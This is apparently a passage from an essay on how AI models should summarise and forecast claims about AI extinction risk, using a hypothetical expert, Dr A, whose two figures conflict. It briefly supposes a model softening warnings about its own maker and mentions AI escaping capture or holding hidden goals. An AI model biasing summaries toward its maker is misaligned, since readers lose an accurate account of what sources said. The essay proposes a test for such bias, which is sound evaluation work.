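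A summariser should report both statements, point out the conflict and leave the numbers unchanged. A forecaster may adjust the numbers to resolve the conflict, but has to say so and present the final estimate as their own.

Suppose Dr A explains on the radio a week later that "come through fine" referred to the next five years. A reader who has both original remarks can see that they were compatible, but a reader who has only the 12.5% figure can't recover either remark and may not realise that the explanation has anything to do with it.

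Some readers will want one number they can use instead of two that conflict. The model can offer one as a forecast. Sherman Kent, the American analyst whose colleagues disagreed about what "serious possibility" meant, thought that forecasters had to give an estimate even when the outcome couldn't be known. He wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a Soviet attack may have been unknowable because the Soviets might not have decided yet, but the analysts still had to decide how likely it was and find words that conveyed their "exact judgment". The same reasoning applies to human extinction, which also depends on decisions that companies and governments haven't made.

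### Two summaries of Dr A

Suppose a model has the full transcript. Dr A works for an AI company and owns shares in it. Dr A supports the warning with one argument, that nobody knows how to control AI much more capable than people, and gives no argument for the reassurance. Nothing in the transcript supplies a date or condition for the second remark. A poor summary might read:

> Leading AI expert Dr A sees a 12.5% risk of AI wiping out humanity but has high confidence that we'll be fine.

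This version is short and clear and sounds balanced, but it attributes to Dr A a number that Dr A never gave, and it leaves out the year 2050. "High confidence" suggests that strong evidence supports the reassurance. "Leading" encourages the reader to trust Dr A, but the text omits the more useful fact that Dr A works for an AI company. Worst of all, it hides the conflict, because a 12.5% risk is compatible with a strong expectation of being fine.

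A good summary would be longer:

> Dr A, who works for an AI company, said there is a 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2050, and a few minutes later said, "I am 95% sure we will come through fine." These figures conflict if they cover the same period, because a 20% chance of extinction leaves at most an 80% chance of coming through fine. Dr A didn't explain the difference.

In the third sentence, the model shows its arithmetic so that a reader can check it, and begins to explain what would remove the conflict. The last sentence makes a claim about the whole interview. A model that had seen only a clip couldn't make that claim, and should instead write that the clip doesn't show whether Dr A explained the difference.

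The good summary doesn't describe Dr A as confused, or as having "admitted" anything or "backtracked". Those descriptions would be guesses about Dr A's state of mind, and the transcript doesn't support them.

### Could the flag discredit a true warning?

Suppose the risk really is 20%. Pointing out that Dr A also said something incompatible with that figure gives people who would rather not worry an excuse to ignore the warning. They might ignore other experts' warnings too, on the grounds that these experts get basic arithmetic wrong.

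A model that hides conflicts only when it believes the warning is choosing what to report based on its own forecast. Another model, with a lower estimate of the risk, could use the same reasoning to hide the warning and keep the reassurance. Readers then couldn't learn from either summary what Dr A had said. Hidden conflicts may also often come out and lose readers' trust, but this is a weaker reason not to hide them, because most interviews get little scrutiny.

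That justifies the flag but doesn't show that it is harmless. Careful wording can limit the harm. The model can write "These figures conflict if they cover the same period", which criticises only the numbers, rather than "Dr A contradicts own doomsday claim", which invites readers to dismiss the person. It can also add that neither remark rules out extinction. An experiment could measure any remaining harm by giving readers the interview with no flag, a neutral flag or a mocking one, then asking how seriously they take the risk and how much they trust Dr A.

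Flagging contradictions could also punish experts for voicing doubt. If models treated every sign of doubt as a contradiction, experts would learn to sound certain. An expert who says "about 20%, but I change my mind every week" has given one estimate and been honest about how often it changes, so the statement doesn't contradict itself. Models can avoid most of these mistaken flags by using the six-question test first.

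Reporting contradictions still puts experts who say more at some disadvantage, because they have more chances to contradict themselves. Dr D, whose views are extreme but consistent, will never be flagged for inconsistency. A fair summary of Dr D would therefore mention a different weakness, such as the lack of any argument for being so certain. A model that reports the support each expert offers doesn't treat rigid experts more leniently. The objection that flagging contradictions favors rigid experts does hold against programs that automatically penalize each flag, since they would reward Dr D for holding only one view.

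### Could it create false balance?

The good summary gives about equal space to the warning and the reassurance. That would be misleading if Dr A had spent fifty minutes on the danger and one sentence on hope. In that case, the summary should make the imbalance clear, for example by noting that the reassurance was a single remark at the end of an interview mostly about risk.

Models also have to weigh experts who disagree with each other. OpenAI wants models to give views attention in proportion to their acceptance and evidential support, which is sensible, but a view can be popular with little evidence behind it. The climate panel avoids this problem by rating evidence and agreement separately. A model could likewise write that many AI researchers think there is a substantial risk, but that the evidence for any particular figure is weak.

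Pairing one optimist with one pessimist often misleads readers about what experts think. Most of the researchers surveyed in 2023 fell somewhere between Yann LeCun's near-zero estimate of doom and Roman Yampolskiy's near-certainty. An article that quotes only those two may look even-handed, but it leaves out the views in between.

Some questions don't need balance. OpenAI tells models to avoid "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view. For example, Coxon did not put the risk at 10%, so a model that reported "differing accounts" of whether he did would be spreading the error.

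### A forecast note

Suppose the user asks how likely AI is to wipe out humanity by 2050, and supplies Dr A's interview as background. The 4% in this note is made up for the example.

> I estimate a roughly 4% chance that AI kills every human by the end of 2050. This already allows for the chance that governments regulate AI or that nobody builds superintelligence. I based it mainly on the judgement of AI specialists and forecasters, who disagree widely and have no track record on this question. Dr A gives two conflicting figures, 20% and 5%, so I used their midpoint, 12.5%, which raised my estimate by less than half a percentage point. Dr A owns shares in an AI company, and the company that trained me also sells AI. I could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. I would raise the estimate if an AI system escaped and evaded capture for a month, and lower it if researchers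 could reliably detect hidden goals in advanced models.

The number comes first because the user asked for it, and ODNI likewise tells analysts to put the main message up front. "Kills every human" replaces "doom" so that readers don't mistake the estimate for one that includes loss of control. Stating what the overall figure allows for keeps readers from comparing it with a conditional estimate such as Paul Christiano's.

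The sentence about specialists and forecasters follows Davila Montenegro's advice to say when a probability is only somebody's judgement. The note mentions Dr A's shares without using them to dismiss the warning. The range of doubt has its own sentence, which keeps it separate from the estimate. The final sentence gives the reader something to watch for, as both ODNI and Davila Montenegro recommend.

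The effect of Dr A's interview is easy to calculate. Say the model would have answered 4% without it, and gives Dr A a twentieth of the weight, as one expert among twenty. Then the new estimate is

0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 12.5% = 3.8% + 0.625% ≈ 4.4%.

If the model used Dr A's 20% instead, it would get 4.8%, and if it used the 5% implied by the reassurance, it would get 4.05%. Which figure it uses matters little when there is plenty of other evidence. It matters a lot when the interview is the model's only source, and the note should then give the whole range.

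### When the model's maker is one of the sources

Coxon worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and said that neither was acting responsibly. Anyone who asks ChatGPT or Claude about his posts is therefore asking a company's product to summarise a complaint about that company. The summary could be biased in either direction. A developer might benefit from keeping customers calm or from a reputation for taking danger seriously, and a model might also be unusually hard on its maker to appear independent.

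OpenAI's rules cover part of this question. In one Model Spec example, a user asks for a critique of OpenAI, and the model would violate the spec by refusing on the grounds that OpenAI made it. OpenAI has also promised never to use system messages, the instructions it places before a conversation, to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity.

The promise covers deliberate instructions in OpenAI's own products, but bias can arise in other ways. OpenAI acknowledges that training can teach a model unintended behaviour. Outside developers who build on its models may also explicitly switch off the objectivity rule. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has the model argue against affirmative action, and the user may not know about the instruction. A developer could make a news chatbot take a side on AI risk in the same way, though OpenAI's usage policies forbid some forms of deception.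 A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* also worried that companies might give different aims to the models they use internally.

The Model Spec also has an example that could be turned into a good test. To illustrate fairness, OpenAI describes two identical proofs, one by Mike and one by Maria, which should get the same mark. Researchers could similarly give a model the same interview twice, once with its maker's name in it and once with a rival's, and compare the summaries. If the model keeps the warning about the rival but softens the one about its maker, it is biased. Running this test on thousands of interviews would cost little.

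The objection has a fairly good answer for a summary, because readers can also check the quotations against the original. A forecast is harder to check. Readers who are told that a company that sells AI trained the model know to be careful, but not how much to adjust the forecast. Asking several companies' models doesn't help much either, since those companies all sell AI.

### Do the caveats hide the main point?

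The forecast note is long, and many people will read only its first sentence. Excessive length is a fair complaint about a lot of AI writing. In March 2026, OpenAI advertised an update to one of its models partly by saying it used fewer unnecessary caveats. The update was also meant to reduce overly declarative phrasing, and a model can easily improve on one of these while getting worse on the other.

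The solution is to choose caveats by what they do. The year 2050 and the conflict between Dr A's numbers both change what a reader should conclude, so they have to stay. "Experts disagree about AI" and "the future is hard to predict" apply to every article on the subject, so they can go. If there is room for only one sentence, the good summary can shrink to this:

> Dr A put the risk of extinction by 2050 at 20% but was also "95% sure we will come through fine", and didn't reconcile the two.

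That is only four words longer than the poor summary. The most important caveats are usually short, so length is rarely a good reason to omit them. A model can also cut the forecast note to its first two sentences and the one about being wrong by a factor of five, and give the rest to anyone who asks.

### When to ask for the original

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* requires analysts to cite any source that a judgement, estimate or confidence level depends on. Pangea Research's *Show Your Work* quotes the ODNI document's preference for "the most original source" with the information in a usable form. For an expert's remark, that normally means the recording or the full transcript.

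A model with web access should look for the transcript before asking the user for it. If it can't find one and the user is just curious about Dr A, it can answer now and note that the full interview might explain the conflict. But if the user plans to publish a claim that Dr A contradicted themselves, the model should ask for the transcript first, because a missing clause could make the accusation false.

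For example, the El País headline quotes Geoffrey Hinton as giving a 1% chance. Without his full answer, a model shouldn't report that he has cut his estimate, and a forecaster shouldn't use the 1% as his current view.

### When to decline to give a number

In a summary the rule is simple. If the speaker gave no number, the summary shouldn't contain one.

For forecasts, the climate panel and the intelligence agencies give nearly opposite advice. In their guidance for the panel, Mastrandrea and colleagues mostly reserve probabilities for findings in which authors have high confidence. Where the processes are "poorly known or not amenable to measurement", authors should describe the evidence and the agreement in words. Under that rule, an assessment of extinction risk from AI would probably contain the phrase "limited evidence, low agreement" and no percentage. ODNI tells intelligence analysts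 not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

ODNI's advice is better for a user who has asked for a forecast. If the model refuses to give one, the user is likely to fall back on whichever figure they saw last, perhaps from a headline like Chen's, or to treat the risk as zero. The model can still add the climate panel's description in words, so the user knows how little evidence supports the number.

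The panel's caution makes more sense when readers would mistake the number for a measurement. If an insurer wants to put a probability of extinction into a pricing formula, or a student wants "the scientific estimate" for an essay, the model should decline to present a single figure as a measurement. It can give the range of expert estimates and say that they are judgements.

A model also shouldn't give a probability until it's clear which event the probability is for. If a user asks for its p(doom), for example, the model can ask what they mean by doom, or it can choose a meaning, state it, and answer on that basis.

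Finally, a model with no basis for an estimate shouldn't answer 50%. The climate panel warns its authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, because on its scale the phrase means a probability between 33% and 66%. If a model used the phrase that way about human extinction, a reader who took it literally would think that humanity had at least a one in three chance of dying out.
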